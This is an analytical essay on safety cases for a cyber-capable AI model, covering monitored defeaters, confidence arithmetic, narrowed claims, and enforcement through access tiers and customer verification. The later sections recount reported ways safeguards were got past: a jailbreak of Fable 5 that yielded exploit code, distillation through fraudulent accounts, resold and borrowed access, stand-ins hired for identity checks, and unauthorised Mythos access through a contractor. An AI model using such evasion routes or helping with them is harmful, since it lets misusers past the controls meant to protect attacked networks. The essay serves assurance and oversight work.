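Suppose the developer has made 98 checks and found nothing wrong, so belief is 0.98 and uncertainty is 0.02. If the next check found a violation, simple counting would raise disbelief only to about 0.01, because the 98 good results would outweigh the bad one. Herd and colleagues therefore designed their update rule to impose an immediate penalty that moves belief to disbelief.

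When an indicator is updated infrequently, the developer can also give old results less weight. If the 98 checks were old enough to count for only a tenth as much, belief would fall to 0.83 and uncertainty would rise to 0.17, while disbelief would stay at zero. This is a sensible way to treat monitoring that has stopped, because the developer has learned nothing bad but knows less than it did. The developer would still have to choose how fast old results lose weight and how much uncertainty should lead it to restrict the model.

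### A register for the running example

The table below applies the procedure to all four conditions. The thresholds, times and job titles are invented.

| Defeater | Indicator and threshold | Responsible person | Fallback action and deadline | Evidence expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone outside a verified organisation is using the model | Daily review of logins; one from an unfamiliar network that the customer cannot explain | Head of customer verification | Suspend the account within one hour | After 24 hours without a review |
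| 2a. A customer has fine-tuned the model | Hourly count of customers' training jobs on the model; one or more | Head of engineering | Delete the altered copy and suspend the account within one hour | After three hours without a count |
| 2b. An outsider has obtained the weights | Continuous log of transfers from the servers that hold the weights; one unapproved transfer | Head of security | Disconnect the servers within five minutes | After ten minutes without a log |
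| 3. The service has connected the model to an untested tool | Comparison with the tested list every ten minutes; one mismatch | Engineer on duty | Disconnect the tool within five minutes | After one hour without a comparison |
| 4. Attackers can evade the safeguards | Monthly retests with the latest known techniques, and reports from outsiders; one method that yields serious help with an attack | Head of safeguard testing | Block the method or withdraw the model within 24 hours | After 35 days without a retest |

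The second condition takes up two rows because its halves need different responses. The developer can delete a fine-tuned copy on its own servers, but disconnecting the servers will not recover weights that a thief already has. The monitoring in row 2b is useful mainly for interrupting a theft in progress, so the safety case has to rely much more on preventing theft than on responding to it.

Row 3 is narrower than the original condition because the developer can check only the tools that its own service connects. A customer can copy code out of the model's reply and run it on a machine that the developer cannot see, which in effect gives the model a new tool. The developer might forbid other tools by contract, but it would need a separate argument that customers comply, or that the danger is tolerable if they don't.

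The fourth condition is the hardest. It originally required that attackers be no better at evading the safeguards than the testers were. No measurement can establish that, because the developer does not know who the attackers are or what they can do. The developer mostly sees the attempts that its safeguards catch, and an attacker who has found a new trick may look like an ordinary customer.

Reading a sample of conversations is an unreliable way to find successful attacks. If attackers have succeeded in 20 conversations and staff read a random 1% of all conversations, there is an 82% chance that the sample contains none of the 20. If it does contain one, staff still have to recognise it.

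The developer can instead try to break its own safeguards every month, which is why row 4 refers to retests and outside reports. But this changes the condition being monitored, because a clean retest is evidence that the developer's testers cannot evade the safeguards with the techniques they know. Someone else may have a better technique and keep it secret, so the retests face the same scope challenge as the original tests. The monitored defeater can cover the methods that testers discover or outsiders report. The developer must either accept the possibility of a secret method as a residual risk and explain why it is tolerable, or weaken the top-level claim.

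The Defeater Cards that Gohar and colleagues propose could hold much of this register. Each card has fields for the affected claim, the trigger, the monitoring and mitigation, their limitations and any residual risk. One of the 16 documentation criteria that the team derived from 46 papers covers monitoring arrangements and re-evaluation triggers. The "Who?" section is for the people or software that helped identify and review the defeater, but the template has no separate field for who must respond or by when. Its examples of a defeater's status are open, mitigated and residual, so a developer would have to add a status for "refuted until a given date".

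Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which people omit, misclassify or selectively include defeaters to make a safety case look robust. A register makes this easy, because the developer could fill thirty rows with things software can check, such as tool lists and version numbers, and leave out attackers altogether. A reviewer should therefore look for missing conditions before reading the listed ones.

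### Safeguards, alarms and residual risks

A safeguard acts on the system or its users to prevent harm. A filter that blocks harmful requests, for example, might block hundreds a day without casting any doubt on the safety case. A monitored defeater concerns whether the safety case's argument still holds, which in this example means whether attackers have found a way past the filter. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that a developer who discovers a flaw can add a monitor to the running system that detects the hazardous condition and masks it. In the terms used here, that monitor is a safeguard, because it changes the system so that the original defeater no longer applies.

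An alarm alerts someone to an event. It can serve as the indicator for a monitored defeater, but many alarms are not connected to any claim. Koopman and Kane similarly distinguish their indicators from a vehicle's safety monitor. Some indicator violations may also shut the vehicle down, but an individual vehicle could do nothing useful about many others.

Linking the threshold to a claim also makes it harder to tamper with. Before the gas leak at Bhopal, India, in 1984, the plant's operators turned off the refrigeration unit that kept a toxic chemical cool. As Leveson recounts, they also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, and so lost the chance of an early warning. If that threshold had been part of a claim in a safety case, someone would have had to change the safety case and justify the change before raising it.

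A developer can treat a residual risk as false once they have accepted it, but can treat a monitored defeater as false only while the evidence against it is current. Developers may be tempted to present a residual risk as a monitored defeater by adding an indicator that could never fire. To catch this, a reviewer can ask what reading would make the developer restrict the model, and whether the developer could get that reading if the condition had failed.

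### The objection that defeaters should be temporary

Bloomfield and colleagues call defeaters "transient" and would not want a developer to submit a safety case with any still active, so on their view a register of active defeaters is a list of unfinished work.

The developer can reply that a monitored defeater is not active when the safety case closes, because the developer has refuted it with evidence that the condition currently holds. That evidence will expire, so the developer has to keep renewing it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, with placeholders for claims that somebody must validate during operation and that monitor output can strengthen, weaken or reopen. Assurance 2.0 itself lets exact defeaters remain in a finished argument as working steps, provided the developer has refuted them.

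This deals with the record-keeping, but Assurance 2.0 also requires a safety case to be "indefeasible", meaning the developer must be confident that no credible new information would change the verdict. A register seems to conflict with this requirement, because it lists credible new information that would change the verdict.

The best way to avoid this problem is to put a time limit in the claim, just as one can say that the electric light works now even though it may soon fail. The developer would claim that the condition held at the last check, and that if it fails, the developer will find out and restrict the model within a stated time. A failure next week would not contradict that claim. But the second half is a prediction about the developer's own conduct, and it needs evidence, such as a rehearsal of the fallback action, before the case can close. A reviewer's doubt that the staff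 would suspend a large customer within an hour is an ordinary open defeater, and the developer can't answer it by promising more monitoring.

Accepting this reply therefore means accepting that the safety case is complete only for a limited period. Whoever approves the deployment is relying on the developer to keep funding the checks, and the approval should lapse if the checks stop.

Turning an assumption into a monitored defeater also means accepting that the safety case will sometimes be wrong without anyone knowing, because the claim still counts as true until someone detects that a condition has failed. An untested tool could stay connected for up to 15 minutes, since the check runs every ten minutes and the developer then has five minutes to disconnect it. A new way past the safeguards could remain open for more than a month, or much longer if the testers fail to find it. The developer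 has to treat whatever might happen in that time as a residual risk, and a reviewer who finds that risk intolerable should reject the safety case even if every row of the register is in order.

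## When narrowing a claim answers the objection and when it avoids it

In the running example, the developer first claimed that offering the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattack. After narrowing, it claims this only if the four deployment conditions hold, which cover users, model access, tools and attackers. A reviewer could accept the narrower claim and still oppose the release, for example because they expect customers to resell their accounts.

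### The missing premise

"If the conditions hold, the system is safe" does not imply that the system is safe. To justify a release, the developer needs a further premise:

1. If the conditions hold, the system is safe enough.
2. The conditions hold, and will go on holding while the system is in use.
3. So the system is safe enough to release.

Safety tests on the model mostly support the first line. The second is about customers, staff and attackers, so it needs other evidence. The words "go on holding" also add more than they seem to, because a condition with a 99% chance of holding through any given month has only about an 89% chance of holding through a year.

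Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, work out what the further premise requires. They treat any claim with an assumption attached as a conditional claim. The developer can leave it conditional, but then every claim above it, including the top-level claim, has to carry the same condition. To remove the condition, the developer needs to know how likely the assumption is to hold, and how likely the claim is to be true in either case. In ordinary probabilities:

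P(safe) = P(conditions hold) × P(safe if they hold) + P(conditions fail) × P(safe if they fail)

Developers will often have little data on what happens if the conditions fail. Herd and colleagues recommend a pessimistic estimate in that case.

Some safety cases do argue for the further premise. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns an AI agent trained to be honest through debates between AI systems. The sketch has one claim that the agent's error rate will stay below a limit during deployment, and another that the stakes are low enough to tolerate errors at that rate. A worked safety case for safeguards against misuse also states the two premises separately.

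A narrow claim can also be explicit about what it leaves out. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes a procedure for judging whether an intervention inside a language model has really repaired a fault. A pass applies only to the model, data and test protocol used, and the paper states that a pass is not a claim about safety in deployment. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) proposes similar wording for tests in isolated environments, stating that their results support a claim about deployment only as far as the stated assumptions justify it.

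### How a safety case can look stronger when nothing has changed

In the running example, the developer was 95% confident in each of the four conditions, and therefore only 80% confident in the top-level claim. Suppose it now rewrites the claim to apply only if all four conditions hold. Its confidence in the claim rises to nearly 100%, although the same customers will be using the same model.

The rewording also lets the developer dismiss objections without answering them. If a reviewer suggests that attackers may have improved since the tests, the developer can reply that such attackers are out of scope. The reviewer's doubt is as reasonable as before, but it no longer affects the verdict. A board that sees only the verdict may approve a release it would have questioned under the original wording.

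Barrett and colleagues describe a more general trade-off between the strength of a claim and confidence in the argument for it. In their weather forecast analogy, "It will be sunny all day" is a strong claim, and a listener might have 95% confidence in it if such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20. Similarly, a developer could claim that its system poses no cyber risk at all, with a less convincing argument, or that the probability of losses above a certain amount is at most 1%, which it could probably argue with more confidence. How safe the system seems should depend on both the claim and the confidence in it.

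Adding a condition is another way to weaken a claim, but it can conceal more than a numerical bound does. A board that reads "at most 1%" knows how much risk the developer is asking it to accept, but it cannot learn from "provided that customers use only the tested tools" how often customers will use other tools, or how bad that would be.

### What the 2025 confidence study found

Barrett and colleagues calculated overall confidence in their seven-day shutdown argument in two ways, by multiplying the confidence levels of its parts and by summing the doubts. They counted seven parts: the evidence and a side-claim for each of the three stages, and the side-claim that links the stages. They first made up confidence levels for illustration, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three lower claims given their evidence. With these levels, multiplication gave about 20% confidence overall and the sum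 of doubts gave zero confidence.

The requirement of about 99.3% confidence in each part, *p*, for 95% overall comes out of both methods:

- by multiplication, *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* is about 99.27%
- by the sum of doubts, 7 × (1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* is about 99.29%

The study assumes that the parts are independent and that the argument needs all of them. The first assumption is doubtful, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, because the same budget and staff may support detection, revision and shutdown. If all seven parts always failed together, 95% confidence in each would be enough. Adding up the doubts about each part assumes the opposite extreme, in which no two parts ever fail together.

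In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because both produce very low figures and largely ignore the shape of the argument. But they think multiplication is exactly right for the three stages of this example. Each stage depends on the success of the one before, so the developer can estimate its confidence in shutdown given that detection and revision have succeeded. Multiplying these conditional figures does not require the stages to be independent.

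Deployment conditions are similar, because the safety argument needs all of them. Suppose a developer has 95% confidence in a seven-part argument and then makes it depend on four more conditions, with 95% confidence in each. If they are independent, overall confidence falls to about 77%. To restore 95%, the developer would need about 99.5% confidence in each of the eleven parts.

This doesn't mean a developer should write down fewer conditions. Barrett and colleagues note that more thorough safety cases tend to score worse on these methods because they contain more claims. If the original argument already depended on an unstated condition, its score was too high, and stating the condition corrects it.

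Of the 19 practitioners whose interviews Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and one had a positive view.

### When narrowing raises confidence in the release

Suppose the developer is 98% confident that the release is safe while the model has only the tested tools, and 60% confident if someone connects an untested one. Without a block on new tools, it sees a 50% chance that the service will keep to the tested list all year. With a block and regular checks, that chance is 97%. The formula for P(safe) then gives these invented results:

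| What the developer does | Confidence in the claim as written | Confidence that the release is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the original claim, with no block | 79% | 79% |
| Narrows the claim, with no block | 98% | 79% |
| Narrows the claim and blocks new tools | 98% | 97% |

The block added 18 percentage points, and changing the wording added none. The gain is the increase in the chance that the condition holds (0.47) multiplied by the difference the condition makes to safety (0.38). So narrowing a claim helps when the condition matters to safety and the developer makes it more likely to hold. The developer could also make a failure less dangerous, for example by disconnecting an untested tool within minutes.

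If the developer has no idea what would happen outside the conditions, it can cautiously count every case where a condition fails as unsafe. Suppose it was 80% confident in the original claim and is 95% confident in the narrower one. The narrower argument is better only if the developer is more than 84% confident that all the conditions hold. With four independent conditions, that requires about 96% confidence in each.

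Backups can raise confidence in a claim. For example, the developer might build the service without a fine-tuning function and also count training jobs every hour. Where two independent lines of support eliminate different concerns about a claim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts, so 95% and 90% confidence combine to give 99.5%. They then multiply that by their confidence that the two lines are independent and sufficient. If that is only 90%, the result is about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from the first line alone. The drop is partly an artefact of the formula, which gives no credit to either line if they turn out to be related, but it is still a good reason not to count two checks as independent when they rely on the same logs.

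### Four tests for honest narrowing

The narrowed claim should still cover the decision the safety case is meant to inform. Suppose the developer tests its model with a log-reading tool and limits the claim to customers who use no other tool, but every customer who has signed up wants a code scanner instead. The claim may be true, and its condition is easy to check. No incident will count against it, because it covers none of these customers. But it doesn't help the board decide whether to offer the model with the code scanner.

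Partial coverage is harder to judge. If only one customer in ten uses the scanner, the developer might say that its claim covers 90% of customers. When an argument is split by operating condition, Bloomfield and Rushby weight each part by its share of the risk. Suppose the scanner's users account for half the risk, and the developer is 60% confident that serving them is safe and 97% confident about everyone else. Its overall confidence is then about 79%, whereas weighting by number of customers would have given 93%.

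The scope can also change between the body of a safety case and its top-level claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that DeepMind's text mostly discussed severe harm through scheming by a model in internal use, but the top-level claim in its diagram mentioned neither limit. Someone who read only the diagram might have thought the claim also covered deliberate misuse. The reviewers understood the broader wording to be intentional and to rest on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm of any origin. That assumption would need its own argument.

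A developer should be able to check each condition without already knowing whether harm has occurred. "Provided no user is malicious" is hard to check in this way, because the developer can't observe users' intentions and may learn about them only from an attack. The developer could instead use a condition it can check, such as whether it has verified every organisation with an account. It would then need a separate claim that verified organisations seldom contain attackers, which might be hard to support. The safety case would look weaker, but reviewers could see where the doubt lies. Some conditions can be partly checked. A customer's past conduct is some evidence of its intentions, just as monthly retests are some evidence of attackers' skill.

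A condition that narrows a claim should not restate the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues include circularity in their checklist of defeaters and give the example of a test for a dangerous ability whose designers assumed that AI systems lack it. A reviewer can check a narrowed claim for this fault by asking whether it would still be true of the same model without its safeguards. If the claim assumes that no user is malicious, even an unprotected model poses little risk of deliberate attack, so the safeguard tests add almost nothing to the argument. The condition "provided customers follow the usage policy" sounds like a routine contract term, but it has the same fault if the policy forbids cyberattacks.

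However, a claim can depend mostly on a condition without being circular. A model on a computer with no network connection cannot attack other machines over a network, whether or not it has safeguards. Engineers can build and inspect that isolation. The developer's evidence should then be mainly about the isolation, because the claim depends on it.

Someone should be responsible for the risk that a narrowed claim leaves out. A developer's claim might cover only the tools that its own service connects, while its contract makes customers responsible for any others. Those customers may never have seen the test results and cannot improve the model's safeguards. The people whose networks might be attacked have not agreed to the contract.

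*Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that in safety-critical industries, a "risk owner" or duty holder decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The owner has to know about the risk and be able to act on it. In this example, only the developer can withhold the model, so the developer remains answerable whatever the contract says. Buhl and colleagues add that a safety case may need to explain how the developer will prevent uses outside the case's scope. They also suggest that governments and companies building on the model could address risks the safety case does not cover, but they can do so only if someone tells them about those risks.

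### Ordinary engineering, or moving the risk elsewhere

Engineers routinely narrow their claims. They certify a lift only up to a stated load, and makers of self-driving cars specify the roads and weather in which a car should operate. Lee and colleagues list constraint-based claims among the three main types in AI safety cases. Buhl and colleagues think narrower claims may become necessary as models grow more capable, because developers cannot examine every way people might use a general-purpose system. They suggest that a developer may have to write safety cases for particular applications instead of for general release. On this view, a reviewer who objects to any condition at all is asking for a claim that no engineer can provide.

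The opposing worry is that no safety case will cover the excluded risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* warns of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision. It also criticises separate safety cases for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), because decisions at one stage affect the others. It questions definitions that count only catastrophic harm, asking whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage.

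Narrow safety cases can also depend on each other. The developer might claim that its model is safe if customers supervise the tools they connect to it, while a customer might claim that its product is safe if the model refuses harmful requests. Both claims could be true and their assumptions compatible, yet neither company has shown that the other does what it assumes. A reviewer who sees only one of the safety cases may not notice this.

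Both views are compatible with the arithmetic. The lift's load limit protects passengers because the manufacturer can fit a sensor that stops an overloaded lift from moving. A limit written only in the safety case would not protect anyone. A reviewer can therefore ask what the developer has given up by narrowing the claim. Buhl and colleagues observe that developers have a commercial interest in a broad scope, so a real restriction will usually mean refusing some customers, withholding a feature or paying for checks. If the developer has done none of these, it has probably changed the safety case without restricting the deployment.

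## Enforcing conditions through access restrictions and customer verification

The developer in the running example can control who has an account, which tools an account includes, whether customers can fine-tune the model, and whether the weights leave its servers.

### What each restriction can make true

| Restriction | Condition it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved organisations get accounts | Only verified organisations use the model | Someone else may be using an approved account |
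| The service offers a fixed list of tools | The model has only the tools it was tested with | Customers can feed its answers into tools of their own |
| The service has no fine-tuning function | Customers cannot fine-tune the model | Customers can train a different model on its answers |
| The weights stay on the developer's servers | Customers cannot obtain the weights | An outsider or an employee may steal them |

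Withholding a function is usually more dependable than vetting people. If the service doesn't offer fine-tuning, even a dishonest customer can't fine-tune the model without breaking into the servers. Vetting is less dependable because the developer sees a login and has to infer who is using the account. Keeping the weights in-house makes the other restrictions possible, because the developer can suspend an account or disconnect a tool only while it controls access to the machines that run the model. It loses that control if it publishes the weights.

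A customer without access to the weights can still copy some of the model's abilities by distilling it, or training another model on its answers. In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. A distilled model may be weaker than the original, but its owner decides what safeguards it has. The condition in the running example mentions only fine-tuning and weights, so the developer should either add distillation to it or accept distillation as a residual risk.

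No access restriction can ensure that attackers are no better at evading the safeguards than the testers were, but vetting customers can reduce how often attackers try. If vetting prevented 99% of the 100,000 attempts in the earlier calculation, about one would succeed instead of 100.

Developers can also set access tiers, which apply different restrictions to different groups of customers. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit its use in risky areas such as hacking. Claude Mythos 5.2 has different safeguards and is open only to vetted organisations and researchers.

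Tiers of this kind make the vetting more important, because the people who pass it face weaker safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests for advanced hacking help, such as ways around a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% for customers in the lower of two vetted tiers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in the higher tier, completed 95.0%. On this test, an impostor would gain almost nothing by entering the lower tier but would meet very few refusals in the higher one.

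In the running example, the testers tried to get past a particular set of safeguards. If the developer loosens those safeguards for verified customers, the test results no longer apply to those customers. The developer would need new tests, or an argument that relies mainly on who the customers are.

### Four things that customer verification may establish

A developer may want to know who a customer is, whether they belong to the organisation they name, whether their purpose is legitimate, and whether they will keep to it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, describes how security professionals can apply for looser safeguards, and has requirements of all four kinds:

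- Identity. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.
- Membership of an organisation. An administrator of the organisation's account must apply, using an email address at its domain if it has one. The organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number.
- Legitimate purpose. Applicants describe their security work. Those who want the tier for offensive work, such as authorised break-ins, also need outside evidence, which could be an accreditation or a recent client reference.
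- Continued good conduct. Anthropic by default keeps customers' data so that it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

Proof of identity doesn't establish a customer's affiliation, intentions or future conduct. A genuine passport shows who its holder is, but the holder may have left the company last month, be working for a criminal group, or be an honest employee who turns against the company next year. Proof that a company exists has similar limits, since criminals can register companies.

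Purpose is especially hard to check in advance. A certificate in offensive security shows that someone can break into computers, but not whose computers they will break into. In a demonstration in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asked for a test of an attack on a live server. GPT-5.5 declined, even with the looser safeguards for verified defenders, while GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out the test. Such a test would be routine if the server's owner had agreed to it and a crime otherwise, but the wording of the request does not show whether the owner had agreed.

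Anthropic requires customers' in-house red teams, which attack their own organisation's systems to test them, to confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. However, Anthropic relies on the customer's word for this.

Several of the programme's security requirements also depend on customers telling the truth. Organisations "attest" that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic's software enforces other requirements. For example, if an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit of 75 users in the offensive tier, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. In a safety case, the developer can support an enforced rule by testing its own software. For a rule that customers only attest to, the safety case must also claim that customers tell the truth, which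 the developer could check by auditing a sample of them.

Even if a developer verified organisations perfectly, it would learn little about their staff. Suppose 200 approved organisations each give 75 people access, and one person in 10,000 misuses it in a given year. With 15,000 users, there is a 78% chance of at least one case of misuse that year. The condition in the running example, that only verified organisations use the model, would still be true, because the person misusing it works for one of them. The developer needs a separate condition about what customers' staff do with the model.

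### Resold, stolen and borrowed accounts

Most figures on fraudulent accounts come from the ordinary tiers, where checks are lighter. Anthropic linked about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies. These accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a typical one may not have looked unusual.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it believes that the companies got around this limit by buying access from proxy services, which resell it through networks of fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and that new accounts replaced any that Anthropic banned.

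Resale also serves individual buyers. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service that researchers at the security company Okta found on underground forums. The service said it pooled cloud accounts that came with free credit and charged 5–15% of the official price. A configuration error revealed 881 users, 872 of them active. A similar service had an estimated 970 users. Anthropic could have checked every account in the pool without learning who any of these users were.

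Stricter identity checks seem to have created a market for getting past them. In *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, Antipov (November 2026) reported that sellers were offering synthetic documents and stand-in account owners. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* describes intermediaries in Russia who charge 4,000–5,000 roubles and recruit Central Asian workers to pass the check in the customer's place. A stand-in's documents can be genuine. Life.ru is a tabloid and took the story from a Telegram channel, so the details are uncertain, but the story is consistent with Antipov's report.

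People may not know that someone else is using their verified identity. Fingerprint's *6 takeaways from Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report for fraud and risk teams* describes a case in which victims completed real identity checks and a fraudster then took over their verified sessions. Fingerprint sells device-recognition tools, so it has an interest in stressing this weakness, but the case comes from a threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026. In another case from that report, the operator of more than 20 fake dating apps used resellers and proxies to obtain and repeatedly switch access, according to NDTV Profit's *Chinese Firm Used Claude To Create Thousands of AI Dating Personas*.

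Anthropic's threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of them, a case of illicit distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. This is some evidence that the extra restrictions work. But few people had access to Mythos in that period, Fable was generally available only for a few days in June and then from July, and Anthropic could report only the misuse it had found.

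None of these figures is an error rate for customer verification. To calculate one, a developer would need to know how many impostors applied and how many passed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a rate for its vetted cyber tiers, so no public statistic supports the 95% confidence that the running example assigns to this condition.

The developer could gather some evidence of its own by paying testers to apply under false identities. If it rejected all 60 such applications, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar attempts would succeed. This would at least give it a numerical estimate to debate, though real fraudsters may be better at deceiving it than the testers, which is the scope challenge again.

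### Resellers and cloud platforms

Many legitimate customers use a model through another company, such as a cloud provider or a business that has built a product on it. The developer then has to decide whether "customer" means that company or the people it serves.

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep customers from giving outsiders direct access to their less restricted models. Customers in OpenAI's vetted tiers may not resell or share their access, or build it into products for outsiders. OpenAI refers companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme. Anthropic lets customers use its models to serve outsiders in some cases, but it must approve each service separately. A security firm's staff can use Claude for a client if the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic will also consider defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its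 raw output, but it does not yet accept applications for products that let users prompt the model.

These rules let the developer vet a few intermediaries instead of all their clients. They work only if the intermediaries obey them, and an intermediary that secretly passes on its access is hard to distinguish from a customer with high usage.

Developers may also see less of what happens on cloud platforms. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it might limit its more permissive models on third-party platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose of a request. Anthropic checks that an applicant administers the cloud account it wants to use, and by default it requires that people can review conversations its software has flagged. Amazon's Bedrock platform does not yet support such reviews, so only organisations that Anthropic has exempted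 from data retention can use the programme there. Anthropic may have good reason to trust these organisations, but it has less data to review and so has to rely more on its original vetting.

### The limited release of Mythos

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for general release. It gave access to launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic thus enforced the condition that only chosen organisations use the model, which is close to the condition in the running example.

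Within weeks there were reports that it had failed. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview continuously since its release and still had access. One member was a contractor for Anthropic, and leaked information about the company's past practices had helped the group work out where to find the model. The group was reportedly not using the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. This statement did not confirm the access, and Anthropic does not appear to have published the result.

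If the report is right, nobody had to deceive Anthropic about being a customer, so better customer verification would not have helped. The developer in the running example would have the same gap, because it reviews customers' logins every day but not those of its own staff, contractors and suppliers, who can also reach the model. The condition should say that only verified organisations and authorised staff use the model, and the login review should cover both groups.

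Anthropic has since widened access considerably. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so, and each new organisation had to meet security requirements first. By October, security professionals could apply for newer Mythos models through the Cyber Verification Program. Individuals can now apply for the defensive tier too, and Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two days. That may be enough time to check documents, but it leaves little time to investigate an applicant's purpose. Anthropic limits the risk by keeping more of its safeguards in place for that tier.

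### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI chose to verify many more people from an early stage. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the programme as a pilot in February. In April the company said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it added new tiers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations it said were getting Mythos Preview.

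The programme now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software, and individuals can apply. Red also covers authorised attacks, and OpenAI has closed it to individual applicants, though a few individuals have access as exceptions.

OpenAI enforces two conditions: a verified person or organisation must hold the account, and they must use it only for authorised work. Its support for the first condition is much stronger. Individuals have to prove their identity, be at least 18 and sign in with a hardware key, a small physical device without which a stolen password is useless. The key protects customers from account theft, but it does not stop a dishonest customer from lending out the account. For the second condition, OpenAI relies on the customer's description of the work, contract terms, monitoring and the remaining safeguards.

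The checks have become stricter as the models have improved. Daybreak Blue customers get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but face the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, which are loosened only for Daybreak Red customers. GPT-6 Cyber requires an additional approval on top of Red, and software can reach it only from approved network addresses. The stricter checks are sensible because a verification error does more harm when the model is more capable.

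OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed any case of an impostor reaching the Red tier. It also does not appear to publish how many accounts it has suspended or how many applicants it has caught lying, so the lack of known failures is weak evidence that the checks work.

### The June 2026 limits on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the US government imposed conditions of its own. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered its own foreign staff.

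The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It had checks on some users' identities, but these did not establish nationality, so it could meet the condition only by switching off both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls for establishing nationality.

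The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and also found no risks beyond those of other public models. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders have mostly heard Anthropic's side.

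On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5. The commerce secretary confirmed the decision (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about serious ways around its safeguards. None of these changes gave Anthropic a way to check nationality, so a similar order might force it to shut everything down again.

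OpenAI faced a different condition with GPT-5.6 Sol. The company said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of trusted partners and had told the government who they were. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, put the number of customers at roughly 20. OpenAI did not name them, so outsiders could not check the list or learn why those companies were on it.

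The preview lasted less than two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the general release on 9 July and quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the government. No failure of the access list seems to have become public. OpenAI could enforce the condition because it only had to check accounts against a list of about 20 names. Anthropic would have had to determine the nationality of everyone using a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

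### The objection that restrictions are unfair

Restrictions keep out many people with good reasons to use a model. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, when Project Glasswing had about 200 partners. Even if "hundreds of thousands" means only 200,000, the number of partners was about one-thousandth of the number in need. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders still faced high refusal rates from the leading models.

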